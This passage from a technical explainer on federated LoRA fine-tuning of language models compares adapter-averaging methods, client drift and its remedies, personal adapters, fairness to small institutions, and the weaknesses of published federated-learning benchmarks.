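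With ten clients of equal rank, each client downloads ten times as much as it uploads and receives every other client's factors. Wang and colleagues suggest cutting these factors into rank-one pieces and shuffling them, which hides who sent each piece but not its contents. According to *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026), FLoRA has no averaging error, but restarting the adapter introduces a substantial error. The model's weights retain the update from earlier rounds, but each client has to find useful directions for $A$ again.

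### Clients with different ranks

A hospital with a large GPU may be able to train a rank-64 adapter while another can only train one of rank 4. Matrices of different sizes cannot be averaged directly. The simplest solution is to pad the smaller ones with zeros, average, and cut the result back to each client's size. This almost erases whatever only the largest adapter contains. If just one of ten equal clients uses a certain dimension, averaging divides its parts of both $B$ and $A$ by ten, so their product is a hundredth of the original when it should be a tenth.

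Stacking can combine adapters of any rank. Wang and colleagues gave ten clients ranks from 4 to 64 and trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama on a set of complex instructions. GPT-4 scored the resulting model's answers at 4.14 on average, compared with 3.51 for zero-filling and 4.21 for FLoRA when every client used rank 16. In one test with the smaller TinyLlama, however, FLoRA's accuracy fell from 30.8% with equal ranks to 18.5% with mixed ones.

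*Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources* (Bai et al., 2024) proposes another approach, FlexLoRA. The server multiplies out each client's $B_iA_i$, averages the products, and uses singular value decomposition to split the average into rank-one pieces ordered by size. A rank-64 client receives the 64 largest pieces and a rank-4 client the four largest. Their sum is as close to the exact average as a matrix of that rank can be, but each client loses the remaining pieces every round. The server also has to decompose a full-size matrix for every adapted layer. Bai and colleagues consider this negligible compared with training a language model, while Chen and colleagues left FlexLoRA out of their main comparison because of its memory and computing needs.

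Bai and colleagues simulated more than 1,600 clients, each with its own language task, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters. With FedIT, all clients had to use the smallest rank, and the model's answers on new clients' tasks scored 61.3 for overlap with reference answers. With FlexLoRA, clients could use ranks between 8 and 200, and the score was 61.3 to 62.2, depending on how many clients had large adapters. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so any gain could be chance. In a version with a simpler optimiser, the gain was 0.9 to 1.5 points, more than that version's scores varied between runs.

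Larger adapters probably explain FlexLoRA's gain over FedIT better than exact averaging does. When Bai and colleagues gave every client a rank-8 adapter, the two methods' loss curves were nearly the same.

### Rotating the factors first

FedRot-LoRA still averages $B$ and $A$ separately, but each client first rotates its factors towards a common reference. In odd rounds, the client finds the rotation that brings its $A$ closest to the shared $A$ from the previous round. It applies this rotation to $A$ and the matching one to $B$, which leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. In even rounds, it aligns $B$ instead. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 limits how much of the rotation the client applies, because the shared factors are an unreliable reference early in training.

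This adds no traffic and very little computation, because the client only has to decompose an $r$ by $r$ matrix. At an even rank, flipping all the signs is a rotation, so the method can keep $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$ from cancelling. But it only reduces the error. The two hospitals would still get 3 instead of 2.5, because single numbers can't be rotated.

### Does an exact average produce a better model?

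With few clients, the largest clear gain comes when training has a single round. Singhal and colleagues split 10,000 maths problems at random among three clients, which fine-tuned Mistral-7B and averaged their adapters once. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, FedEx-LoRA solved 62.6%, compared with 56.9% for FedIT and 62.8% for a model trained on the pooled problems. With Gemma-2 9B, FedEx-LoRA's gain over FedIT was smaller, from 74.6% to 76.2%.

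With only one round, the averaging error remains uncorrected in the finished model. With more rounds, clients continue training from the averaged model and can partly correct the error. When Singhal and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models for 15 or 50 rounds, their method scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than FedIT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

Other experiments with three clients found no advantage. An earlier RoLoRA paper, *Robust Federated Finetuning of Foundation Models via Alternating Minimization of LoRA* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2024), compared RoLoRA with plain averaging at four ranks, with five random seeds each. The average GLUE scores differed by less than 0.2 points at every rank.

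RoLoRA's lead over plain averaging was much larger with 50 clients. When the 2025 paper divided the same amount of data among more clients, plain averaging fell from 88.2% to 70.7%, while RoLoRA fell only from 88.3% to 85.8%. Exact averaging can explain only part of this lead, because FFA-LoRA also averages exactly and reached just 76.5%. Chen and colleagues picked each method's best result on the test set, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

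FLoRA's advantage over FedIT is hard to judge. With Llama, it scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher on a general knowledge test, but the test had only 1,444 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. With TinyLlama trained on one dataset, FLoRA scored 30.8% and FedIT 16.4%. Guessing among the test's four options would score 25%, so the FedIT model had probably stopped answering in the expected format, and the difference is weak evidence of how much it learned.

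Singhal and colleagues also compared three ways of continuing training after an exact average, again with three clients. All three start the next round with the same model and differ only in the adapters that the clients then train. RoBERTa-base scored 84.4 on GLUE when the clients trained FedEx-LoRA's averaged factors, 78.4 when each client kept its own factors, and 53.5 when the clients restarted with new adapters, as in FLoRA. FedIT, which uses an inexact average, scored 83.4. The adapters that clients started the next round with therefore mattered far more than whether the average was exact.

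FFA-LoRA did better in its creators' tests than in most others. With three clients holding similar data, Sun and colleagues found almost no difference on MNLI: FFA-LoRA scored 87.1% and plain averaging 86.9%. When the proportions of each label differed greatly between clients, FFA-LoRA scored 85.1% and plain averaging 82.0% over 20 runs. The standard deviation was 1.1 points for FFA-LoRA and 10.7 for plain averaging, so FFA-LoRA probably helped mainly by avoiding occasional failures. But on commonsense questions, Singhal and colleagues measured 77.4% for FFA-LoRA and 83.6% for FedIT. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) also reports higher accuracy for ordinary LoRA than for FFA-LoRA, even when training with privacy noise.

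Zhang and colleagues reran four of the methods alongside their own FedRot-LoRA. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large at rank 4 on five GLUE tasks, with unevenly divided data and three random seeds. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Exact average? | 3 clients | 10 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | No | 87.1% | 83.6% | 76.8% |
| FlexLoRA | Only before truncation | 87.0% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
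| FFA-LoRA | Yes | 84.5% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| RoLoRA | Yes | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.4% |
| FedRot-LoRA | No | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87.3% |

The two exact methods do not consistently outperform the others, and the best method is inexact. With three clients, much of the difference comes from one task, on which FedIT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Without that task, RoLoRA's lead over FedIT shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.1, and FedRot-LoRA's from 2.2 to 1.0.

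FedIT and FedRot-LoRA used the same learning rate on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. FedRot-LoRA's rotation made the averaging error about 16 times smaller, but accuracy rose only from 95.3% to 95.4%.

Tuning could also account for some of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method, but also five values of $\lambda$ for their own method, FedRot-LoRA, which gave it 20 combinations instead of four. Their highest learning rate was 0.02, whereas Sun and colleagues had searched between 0.1 and 1 for FFA-LoRA. The lower rates may be why FFA-LoRA reached only 76.8% on SST-2 with three clients in Zhang and colleagues' tests, when both Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had measured over 94%.

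The results for text generation are just as mixed. When three clients with similar data fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on maths problems, FedRot-LoRA solved 44.4% and FedIT 42.9%, a gap smaller than FedIT's standard deviation of 1.8 points. In a programming test where six clients each had code in a different language, FedRot-LoRA solved 40.9% of the tasks, FFA-LoRA 38.5% and FedIT only 28.8%, a shortfall well beyond the variation between seeds.

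All of these comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods. For a few hospitals that train over many rounds, the comparisons don't show that exact averaging improves the model more than a better learning rate or a more favorable random seed would. With dozens of clients, or clients whose data differ greatly, plain averaging can fail badly, so a federation should test RoLoRA or FedRot-LoRA against it.

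The server can also measure the error in every round, unless secure aggregation hides the factors. After the last round, the adapter needs no further training, so the server can remove the error by adding the exact average of the updates to the base model, whatever the rank of that average.

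## What happens when the institutions' data differ?

Averaging works best when all clients would change the model in roughly the same way. Real institutions' data can differ in several respects at once:

- Topic: a cancer center writes about chemotherapy, a children's hospital mostly about infections and asthma.
- Label frequency: fraud might make up one payment in 200 at an online bank and one in 20,000 at a savings bank.
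- Language or style: doctors at one hospital write full sentences in German, while those at another write English abbreviations like "SOB" for shortness of breath.
- Quality: one hospital's annotations come from specialists, another's from billing codes that are often wrong.
- Quantity: in an example from Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, nine hospitals have tens of thousands of labelled records each and a tenth has 200.

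Clients may also want the model to do different tasks. One bank might need it to summarize complaints, and another to sort them by product. *FLAME* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that clients of real language models often differ in this way, as well as in how common each label is.

Differences in the amount of data each institution has do little harm to the average on their own. If all ten hospitals' records were random draws from one collection, the small hospital's update would be noisier than the others but would, on average, point in the same direction.

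### Client drift

During local training, each client moves towards the best parameters for its own data, which may not be the best for everyone's. Researchers call this client drift. Suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, and two hospitals of equal size have the losses

$$F_1(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad F_2(w) = \tfrac{3}{2}(w-4)^2$$

The first hospital's loss is lowest at 0 and the second's at 4. The second loss has three times the curvature, so the average loss is lowest at 3 rather than at the midpoint, 2.

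With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step takes the first hospital 10% of the way to its own optimum and the second 30%. If both start at 3, they move by −0.3 and +0.3, which cancel, so FedAvg stays at the joint optimum. After $K$ steps, however, they have covered $1-0.9^K$ and $1-0.7^K$ of the way, and the moves cancel at

$$w = \frac{4\,(1-0.7^K)}{(1-0.9^K)+(1-0.7^K)}$$

| Local steps per round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
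|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where FedAvg settles | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| Share of the remaining distance covered per round | 20% | 62% | 81% | 99.7% |

With more local steps, FedAvg converges faster but to a worse solution. With 50 steps, both hospitals nearly reach their own optima every round. The average then ends up near 2, because it no longer reflects that errors raise the second hospital's loss more.

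*Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) calculates the largest possible error for quadratic losses with any number of clients and parameters. This error grows in proportion to how much the clients' gradients differ at the joint optimum. It is zero if all clients have the same optimum, an assumption that *FedSplit* (2020) calls unrealistic.

According to *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021), the gap for quadratic losses is on the order of the learning rate times $K-1$, so a federation can shrink it by lowering the rate as training goes on. At a rate of 0.01, training with ten local steps would settle at 2.93. But *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves that, with a constant rate and more than one local step, FedAvg can miss the optimum no matter how small the rate is.

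A gap also appears if clients take different numbers of steps. If the first hospital takes two steps per round and the second takes one, FedAvg settles at 2.45. Step counts can easily differ, because a hospital with twice as many records takes twice as many steps in one pass over its data.

A language model's loss is not quadratic, and many federations stop after a few rounds, before the model converges. The example therefore explains the direction of the error but not its size in fine-tuning.

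### How experiments simulate different clients

Most researchers have no data from real institutions, so they divide up a public dataset. For each label, they draw the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random fractions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the fractions are. With ten clients and an $\alpha$ of 100, each client gets close to a tenth of the examples with each label. At 0.1, one client often gets most of the examples with a given label. The chance that two random examples with the same label go to the same client is $(\alpha+1)/(10\alpha+1)$, which is 10% at an $\alpha$ of 100, 18% at 1 and 55% at 0.1.

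The same draw also determines how much data each client has. When Naseer and colleagues split 20,000 examples among ten clients at an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the smallest client typically had about 20 and the largest several thousand. If accuracy drops at a low $\alpha$, the cause may be the skewed labels, the clients with very little data, or both. For one combination of model and dataset, the worst client's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by more than 0.25 from one random draw to another.

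Label skew is a poor substitute for differences in writing or instructions. After a Dirichlet split, all clients' texts still come from the same source, and a given text would have the same label at every client. Instructions with free-text answers usually have no labels to skew. *FedSODA* (2025) reports label-skew results on GSM8K, a set of maths problems for which any classes must be artificial.

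Two hospitals may even want different answers for the same note, for example if one records "possible pneumonia" as a diagnosis and the other doesn't. Splitting a dataset by label does not simulate this, and no single model can satisfy both hospitals unless its input identifies which one the note came from.

### Keeping clients from drifting

FedProx adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the server's model:

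$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{server}}\rVert^2$$

If the two hospitals train in each round until they can improve no further, the shared model settles at 2.00 without the penalty, at 2.40 with a $\mu$ of 1 and at 2.87 with a $\mu$ of 10. But with a $\mu$ of 10, each round covers only 16% of the remaining distance, which is slower than if each hospital took a single ordinary step per round, and the model would then settle at exactly 3. Wang proves that, for quadratic losses, FedProx and ordinary local training with small enough steps have the same worst-case trade-off between bias and conditioning, which limits how fast the rounds can converge.

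The FedProx penalty can also make a model worse. *FedACT* (2026) compared methods for training small Llama models from scratch in a federation, using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next tokens higher probabilities. For a model with 250 million parameters, the final perplexity was 36.0 with FedProx and 19.3 with plain local training and averaging. A model trained from scratch has to move far from its starting point, which FedProx discourages. Fine-tuning moves a model much less, so the penalty would probably do less damage there.

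*SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects the direction of each step instead. Every client keeps a control variate $c_k$, an estimate of its own gradient at the server's model, and the server keeps their average $c$. The client then trains with

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla F_k(w) - c_k + c\big)$$

At the joint optimum of 3, the two hospitals' gradients are +3 and −3, which average to 0. Each hospital subtracts its own gradient and adds this average, so the joint optimum is again a point from which neither moves, however many steps it takes.

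SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic, because clients exchange control variates as well as parameters. It suits silos better than phones, since a client that rarely takes part has an outdated control variate $c_k$. In *FedACT*'s comparison, SCAFFOLD had a perplexity of 19.7, no better than plain local training.

*ILoRA* (Zhou and Shang, 2025) applies the same correction to the gradients of the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. On Tiny-ImageNet, an image classification dataset, adding control variates raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.0% at an $\alpha$ of 0.5. At 0.6 and 0.7, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. On seven text datasets, where clients trained adapters of different ranks for RoBERTa, they raised average accuracy from 85.0% to 86.1%. ILoRA's new way of initialising and combining adapters contributed more, since accuracy without control variates was already 85.0%, compared with 81.6% for FedIT.

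Server momentum, used in a family of methods called FedOpt, doesn't change local training. The server adds part of the previous rounds' changes to each new average, which smooths fluctuations when different clients take part in each round. It doesn't remove the bias, because the clients' changes average to zero at the point where FedAvg settles, so momentum doesn't move the model away from it.

### Personal adapters

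These remedies all aim to produce one shared model. If clients need different models, each can keep part of its adapter local. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes FedSA-LoRA, in which clients train both matrices, $A$ and $B$, but send only $A$ to the server. Client $k$ then uses the update $B_k\bar A$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the clients' $A$ matrices and $B_k$ is the client's own matrix.

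They reason that $A$ learns general knowledge and $B$ learns what is specific to a client. For a simple linear model, they argue that the best $B$ for a fixed $A$ depends on the client's inputs, while the best $A$ for a fixed $B$ does not. But the proof of the second claim assumes that $B$ has an inverse, which is impossible because $B$ is a tall, thin matrix. It also assumes that the clients need the same overall change to the model.

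In experiments with three clients, Guo and colleagues found that the clients' $A$ matrices stayed more alike than their $B$ matrices, which grew less alike as the data diverged. Part of the reason is that $A$ starts from shared random values and $B$ from zero. Xiang and colleagues found that after one round of local training, the entries of $B$ were clearly more similar between clients with the same task than between clients with different tasks, but the entries of $A$ were not. This result supports keeping $B$ local, but not the idea that $A$ has learned something general.

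Guo and colleagues compared FedSA-LoRA with plain averaging of both matrices on RoBERTa-Large with three clients. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, plain averaging fell from 92.9% with evenly split data to 90.6% at an $\alpha$ of 0.5, while FedSA-LoRA fell from 93.0% to 92.0%. On two other tasks, the skew barely affected plain averaging, and FedSA-LoRA was 0.7 to 1.4 points ahead at every level of skew. Each figure comes from a single run. FedSA-LoRA also halves the traffic, but it never gives the federation a single finished model, so a hospital that joins later has to train its own $B$ first.

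Clients can also share some of the model's layers and keep the rest local. *FedTreeLoRA* (2026) reports that averaging only the early layers works much better than averaging only the late ones. The more the clients' data differ, the fewer layers they should share.

### Clusters and mixtures of experts

Clustering groups similar clients and averages only within each group. This works if each client clearly belongs to one group, but a hospital with several departments may resemble several. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedSEE for such clients. It gives the model several $B$ matrices, called experts, which share one $A$. A small network called a router sets how much each expert contributes to each input. To build the expert for a task, the server looks for the weighted mix of the clients' matrices with the lowest loss on public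 examples of that task.

They tested it with 12 clients and six language-understanding tasks, using a Dirichlet distribution to mix tasks instead of labels. The average accuracies were:

| Method | One task per client | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 1 | Nearly equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT (one shared adapter) | 61.0% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| IFCA (clustering) | 75.0% | 73.1% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 69.8% |
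| FedSA-LoRA (personal $B$) | 75.6% | 73.4% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| FedSEE (experts) | 76.5% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 70.0% |

Each column uses different test data, so scores can be compared only within a column. A single adapter did badly when each client had a different task mix, but it was as good as any other method when all clients had nearly the same mix. In that case, keeping $B$ local lowered the score by more than three points. A federation therefore needs to know how much its members' data differ before it chooses a method.

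FedSEE did well throughout, but its server needs labelled public examples of every task. Salehi and colleagues used 1,000 per task and found that 100 were enough for FedSEE to keep its advantage. Even 100 may be hard to find for a specialised clinical task.

Xiang and colleagues' FLAME needs no public data. The server groups the clients by how similar their $B$ matrices are after a first round of local training. Each client then uses its own adapter, an average of the other adapters in its group and one average from each of the other groups, again with a router. With 12 clients, four tasks and Llama-3.2-1B, FLAME reached 80.9%, compared with 73.6% for FedAvg. Clients training alone reached 78.5%, so most of the gain came from not averaging everything. Clients download four times as much as with FedAvg, and the model takes 24% longer to answer.

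Testing personal models on their own clients' data can overstate how well they perform. In another of Xiang and colleagues' experiments, some clients had only positive texts to classify and others only negative ones, so a personal model could get full marks by always giving the same answer. When the datasets were split this way rather than evenly, FedAvg's score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 67.4 to 63.4 and FLAME's rose from 76.0 to 77.3, though both scores on the even split varied by almost four points between runs.

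### Does starting from a pre-trained model solve the problem?

Findings seem to conflict on how much these differences matter in fine-tuning. In their survey, Wu and colleagues found that adapters fall further behind full fine-tuning as the clients' data diverge. But Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which non-IID data did less harm to pre-trained language models, including one where plain FedAvg performed about as well as training on pooled data. Naseer and colleagues cite another study, by Nguyen and colleagues, in which clients' updates pointed in more similar directions when training started from a pre-trained model instead of random parameters.

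These findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues compare adapters with full fine-tuning, while Nguyen and colleagues compare starting from pre-trained weights with starting from random ones. Both findings would hold if, for example, differences in the data lowered the score of a model trained from scratch by 20 points, a fully fine-tuned model by 2 points and an adapter by 5 points.

Differences in the clients' data could harm adapters more than full fine-tuning, either because the adapters' rank is too low to hold everything the clients need or because the error from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately grows as clients diverge. To find out which, researchers could fine-tune one pre-trained model on the same splits, both fully and with adapters of several ranks, and combine the adapters with and without exact averaging. The averaging error would be the cause if exact averaging closed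 the gap with full fine-tuning, while low rank would be the cause if raising the rank closed it.

Such a test should also vary the kind of difference, which seems to matter a lot. Label skew lowered RoBERTa-Large's score by 0 to 2.3 points in Guo and colleagues' tests, whereas a single shared adapter scored about 15 points lower than personal ones when Salehi and colleagues gave each client a single task of its own. In *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation*, FedIT improved on the untuned model by 33.1% with IID data and 27.5% with non-IID data, so about five-sixths of the gain remained. Label skew can have a larger effect, though. Zhou and Shang report that FedIT's accuracy fell by 19% when $\alpha$ went from 0.8 to 0.4.

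### Who loses from an average?

Even without drift, a shared model can perform poorly for some members. At the joint optimum of 3, the first hospital in the example has a loss of 4.5 and the second 1.5, although each could reach zero with its own model. With ten local steps, FedAvg settles at 2.39, where the losses are 2.9 and 3.9. The drift raises the average loss but lowers the first hospital's, so correcting it with SCAFFOLD would make that hospital's loss higher.

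Small members have little influence on the average. If the nine large hospitals in Naseer and colleagues' example have 20,000 records each, the one with 200 gets a weight of 0.1%. The model could fail there without visibly affecting the federation's overall accuracy. Even if every client counts equally, ten clients can have an average accuracy of 90% while one is at 30%.

Personal adapters can help a member whose data are unusual but plentiful. In a test by Salehi and colleagues with ten clients and RoBERTa-Large, FedIT averaged 78.1% across all clients but only 64.4% for the three worst-served. FedSEE raised these averages to 82.7% and 72.8%.

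A member with very little data needs the others more. Naseer and colleagues ran 313 experiments on text classification with ten clients. Some of the experiments used Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client and penalises differences between that model and the shared one. For the worst-off client, Ditto improved on training alone by only 4% to 12% as much as FedAvg did. The smallest client's updates were nearly at right angles to the group's, so the majority was not cancelling out what the client had learned. However, the main score used test data from the whole federation, which favours a shared model over one that fits a client's own records.

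The choice of base model also mattered. Naseer and colleagues compared three language models of similar size, trained on general web text, tweets and biomedical abstracts. The lower a model's perplexity on the task's texts, the more it improved the worst client's score over that of a small conventional network. The rank correlation was −0.87 across nine model-dataset pairs, and a fourth model fit the pattern. A federation can measure perplexity on a sample of its texts before any joint training, and the sample should include texts from its smallest members.

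A federation can also change its training objective. The q-FedAvg method gives more weight to members with a high loss, and agnostic federated learning optimises for the worst possible mixture of the members' data. Both methods can reduce accuracy for the larger members. Wrong labels also produce a high loss, so either method can give a hospital with bad labels more influence over the shared model. The federation can detect these problems only if it reports a separate score for each member, which is still uncommon in research.

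## Is the shared model better than one trained alone?

A hospital that is thinking of joining a federation would ideally compare four models on the same test:

- the untouched base model
- the base model fine-tuned on the hospital's own data
- the federated model
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled data

The untouched model's score is needed to tell whether fine-tuning helped at all. The reason to join a federation is the improvement its model offers over one trained alone. The gap between the federated model and a better one trained on pooled data is the performance lost by keeping the data apart. Few studies report all four scores, and a real federation usually can't train the pooled model.

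A fair comparison also requires training settings that suit each model. Suppose five hospitals have 1,000 records each and train for four passes in batches of four. A hospital training alone takes 1,000 steps, as does each hospital in the federation, but the pooled model takes 5,000 consecutive steps. A learning rate or number of passes that suits one model may not suit the others. It would be fairer to tune each model separately and stop training when its score on validation data stops rising.

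The hospital also needs test results on its own patients' data, but most studies test every model on a mixture of all clients' data, which favours the shared model.

### The Sherpa.ai benchmark

Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, compared three of the four models in its May 2026 benchmark, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*. It split public datasets among five simulated institutions and ran four rounds of FedAvg, each with one pass over the data. The models trained alone and those trained on pooled data also got four passes.

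MedQA and MedMCQA consist of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In FPB and FiQA-SA, the model labels financial texts as positive, neutral or negative. Sherpa.ai ran nine models on the medical tests and seven on the financial ones, each with three kinds of adapter, for a total of 96 comparisons. These are some of the accuracies with LoRA:

| Model | Test | Alone (average of five) | Federated | Pooled |
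|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B | MedQA | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3-8B | MedMCQA | 0.542 | 0.712 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B | FPB | 0.691 | 0.863 | 0.872 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FiQA-SA | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.906 |

The federated model beat the average of the five models trained alone in all 96 comparisons. Federation closed about two-thirds of the gap between training alone and training on pooled data for II-Medical-8B on MedQA, and 95% of that gap for Qwen3-8B on FPB.

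Sherpa.ai's data split probably exaggerates this advantage. It gave each institution a different mix of labels, and for the medical exams the label is the letter of the correct answer. One simulated hospital might therefore get mostly questions where the answer is A and another mostly questions where it is C, which doesn't happen in real hospitals. A model trained alone on such data can learn to choose certain letters too often, which lowers its score on a test where the letters are more evenly mixed. Averaging the five models cancels some of these biases, so part of the federation's gain may come from correcting a problem that the split created.

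The results with IA3, a smaller adapter that can change a model less than LoRA can, also suggest that training alone did some harm. On FiQA-SA, LoRA beat IA3 for all seven models when Sherpa.ai pooled the data, but IA3 beat LoRA for five of them when the institutions trained alone. Gemma-3-4B with IA3 scored higher alone (0.856) than with pooled data (0.842). The models may already have been good at this task before fine-tuning, but Sherpa.ai did not test this.

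### When the federation beats pooling

The federated model beat the pooled one in 27 of the 96 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, each would win about half the time. That is roughly what happened on FiQA-SA, where the federated model won 13 times, lost 7 times and tied once. That test set appears to have only 234 texts, so an accuracy near 0.9 has a standard error of about two percentage points, and most of the differences were smaller than that.

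On FPB, federated training scored lower than training on pooled data in 20 comparisons and tied in one, trailing by 1.6 points on average. Each gap is small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent result, so federated training probably does perform slightly worse there.

Some of the federated models' leads over the pooled model are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Federated Llama-3-8B, for example, leads by 4.3 points on MedMCQA, which has thousands of questions. A likelier cause is that Sherpa.ai kept the learning rate constant, so each model's parameters were probably still fluctuating when training stopped. Averaging five models smooths out such fluctuations, and the pooled model's training had no equivalent step. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training might have removed the federated model's lead.

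At least one run also probably went wrong. FineMedLM-o1, another medical model, scored 0.527 on MedMCQA after federated training with LoRA and 0.642 with QLoRA, which trains the same kind of adapter on a less precise copy of the model. QLoRA should not be 11 points better. Sherpa.ai used a single random seed throughout, so its results don't show how often this happens. A lead of one or two points for any single model means little, though the consistent pattern on FPB is more convincing.

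### FlowerTune and scores below chance

FlowerTune, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, covers more models but does not compare them with a model without fine-tuning, a model trained alone or a model trained on pooled data. It therefore ranks base models after federated fine-tuning but does not show whether federation improved them. Among the 26 models in the main comparison, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct did best on finance (84.2%), medicine (62.3%) and programming (53.3%), and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did best on general knowledge (64.5%).

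Many of the other scores are strangely low. On general knowledge, 16 of the 26 models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 1.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning scored 0.3%.

These models probably gave answers that the scoring program could not read as A, B, C or D. If at least a quarter of the readable answers were right, the share of readable answers was at most four times the score, or about 4% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and just over 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores this low are therefore almost useless for measuring the models' knowledge.

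Gao and colleagues did not analyse answer format, but their results on different tests also suggest that it affected scores. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model without instruction tuning scored 71.8% on PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe, and 1.2% on MedMCQA, where they are letters. Medical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The fine-tuning data did not include the test format either. For medicine, the clients trained on flashcards with written answers averaging 349 characters, and the model was then tested on multiple-choice questions without any examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 17.8% on MedMCQA after this training. In Sherpa.ai's benchmark, where the clients trained on MedMCQA questions with the answer letter as the target, the same base model scored 71.0%. Some of that difference must come from training on more relevant questions, but the two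 studies don't show how much.

The finance models failed in another way, probably by giving nearly every text the same label, most likely "positive". Eight models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters all scored 28% to 32% on one dataset, 58% to 63% on the second and 21% to 27% on the third. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. A model may score 40% because it often chooses the wrong answer, or because it often gives the right answer in the wrong format. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, which gives an answer to every question regardless of what the model would have written.

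FlowerTune also trained its models only lightly. Each selected client took at most ten steps of 16 examples per round, so the general-knowledge run used at most 9,600 of its 52,000 instructions. Changing the aggregation method made little difference. On finance, four methods scored between 65.4% and 68.3% with the same base model, while scores across different base models ranged from 36% to 84%.

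### What these benchmarks leave out

Researchers already knew that simulated clients were a weakness. In 2024, Rui Ye and colleagues released OpenFedLLM, a framework for training language models on private data in a federation, and FedLLM-Bench, a set of more realistic tests for instruction tuning and preference alignment (training on people's choices between answers). According to Sherpa.ai, FedLLM-Bench showed that earlier tests had often relied on overly artificial clients and that a fair comparison needs realistic differences between clients. Two years later, Sherpa.ai still divided its datasets by label, and FlowerTune split its datasets into pieces of about equal size.

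Both benchmarks also use public data that may have been in the base models' training data. FPB dates from 2014 and MedQA from 2021, several years before the developers trained most of these models. II-Medical-8B's developer had already tuned it for medical reasoning, possibly on similar questions. If a base model has memorised some test questions, every version of it will score higher, and the differences between training alone, in a federation and on pooled data may shrink. A hospital's private notes are much less likely to have been in the training data, so the gain from fine-tuning on them could be quite different.

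Multiple-choice tests are easy to score but don't resemble the work most hospitals or banks want a language model to do. A model that picks the right drug from four options may still leave it out of a discharge summary. Li and colleagues' test on clinical notes is closer to this work, and in it the federated model performed almost as well as one trained on pooled data.

The most important missing comparison may be with not fine-tuning. An institution could instead use retrieval, where software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, or a stronger general model. Neither Sherpa.ai nor FlowerTune tested these options. Sherpa.ai mentions GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 only as context, and both date from 2023. The largest models in either benchmark were two 24-billion-parameter models in FlowerTune, and the rest had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Institutions that can't send their data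 to an outside model could still run a larger open-weight model on their own computers.

Even among small models, choosing a better one can help as much as joining a federation. On MedQA, II-Medical-8B trained alone scored 0.659, slightly above the 0.651 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored with federated training. But on MedMCQA, the federated Llama model scored 0.710, while II-Medical-8B trained alone scored 0.593. A hospital should first try the best available base model, then test whether federation improves it.

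### Chest X-rays from three countries

Data from different hospitals are a better test than one dataset cut into pieces. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) uses two American collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, along with VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and PadChest from Spain. The study includes all four models, but the researchers trained everything on one machine, and no hospital took part in a live federation.

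BiomedCLIP is not a generative model. It scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "chest radiograph showing pneumothorax". The measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a random image with the finding a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the averages over five findings that all the collections label:

| Test images | Untouched | Own data alone | Federated | Pooled |
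|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.676 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| CheXpert | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.732 | 0.685 |
| VinDr | 0.677 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.885 |
| PadChest | 0.744 | 0.887 | 0.859 | 0.888 |
| Average | 0.687 | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.812 |

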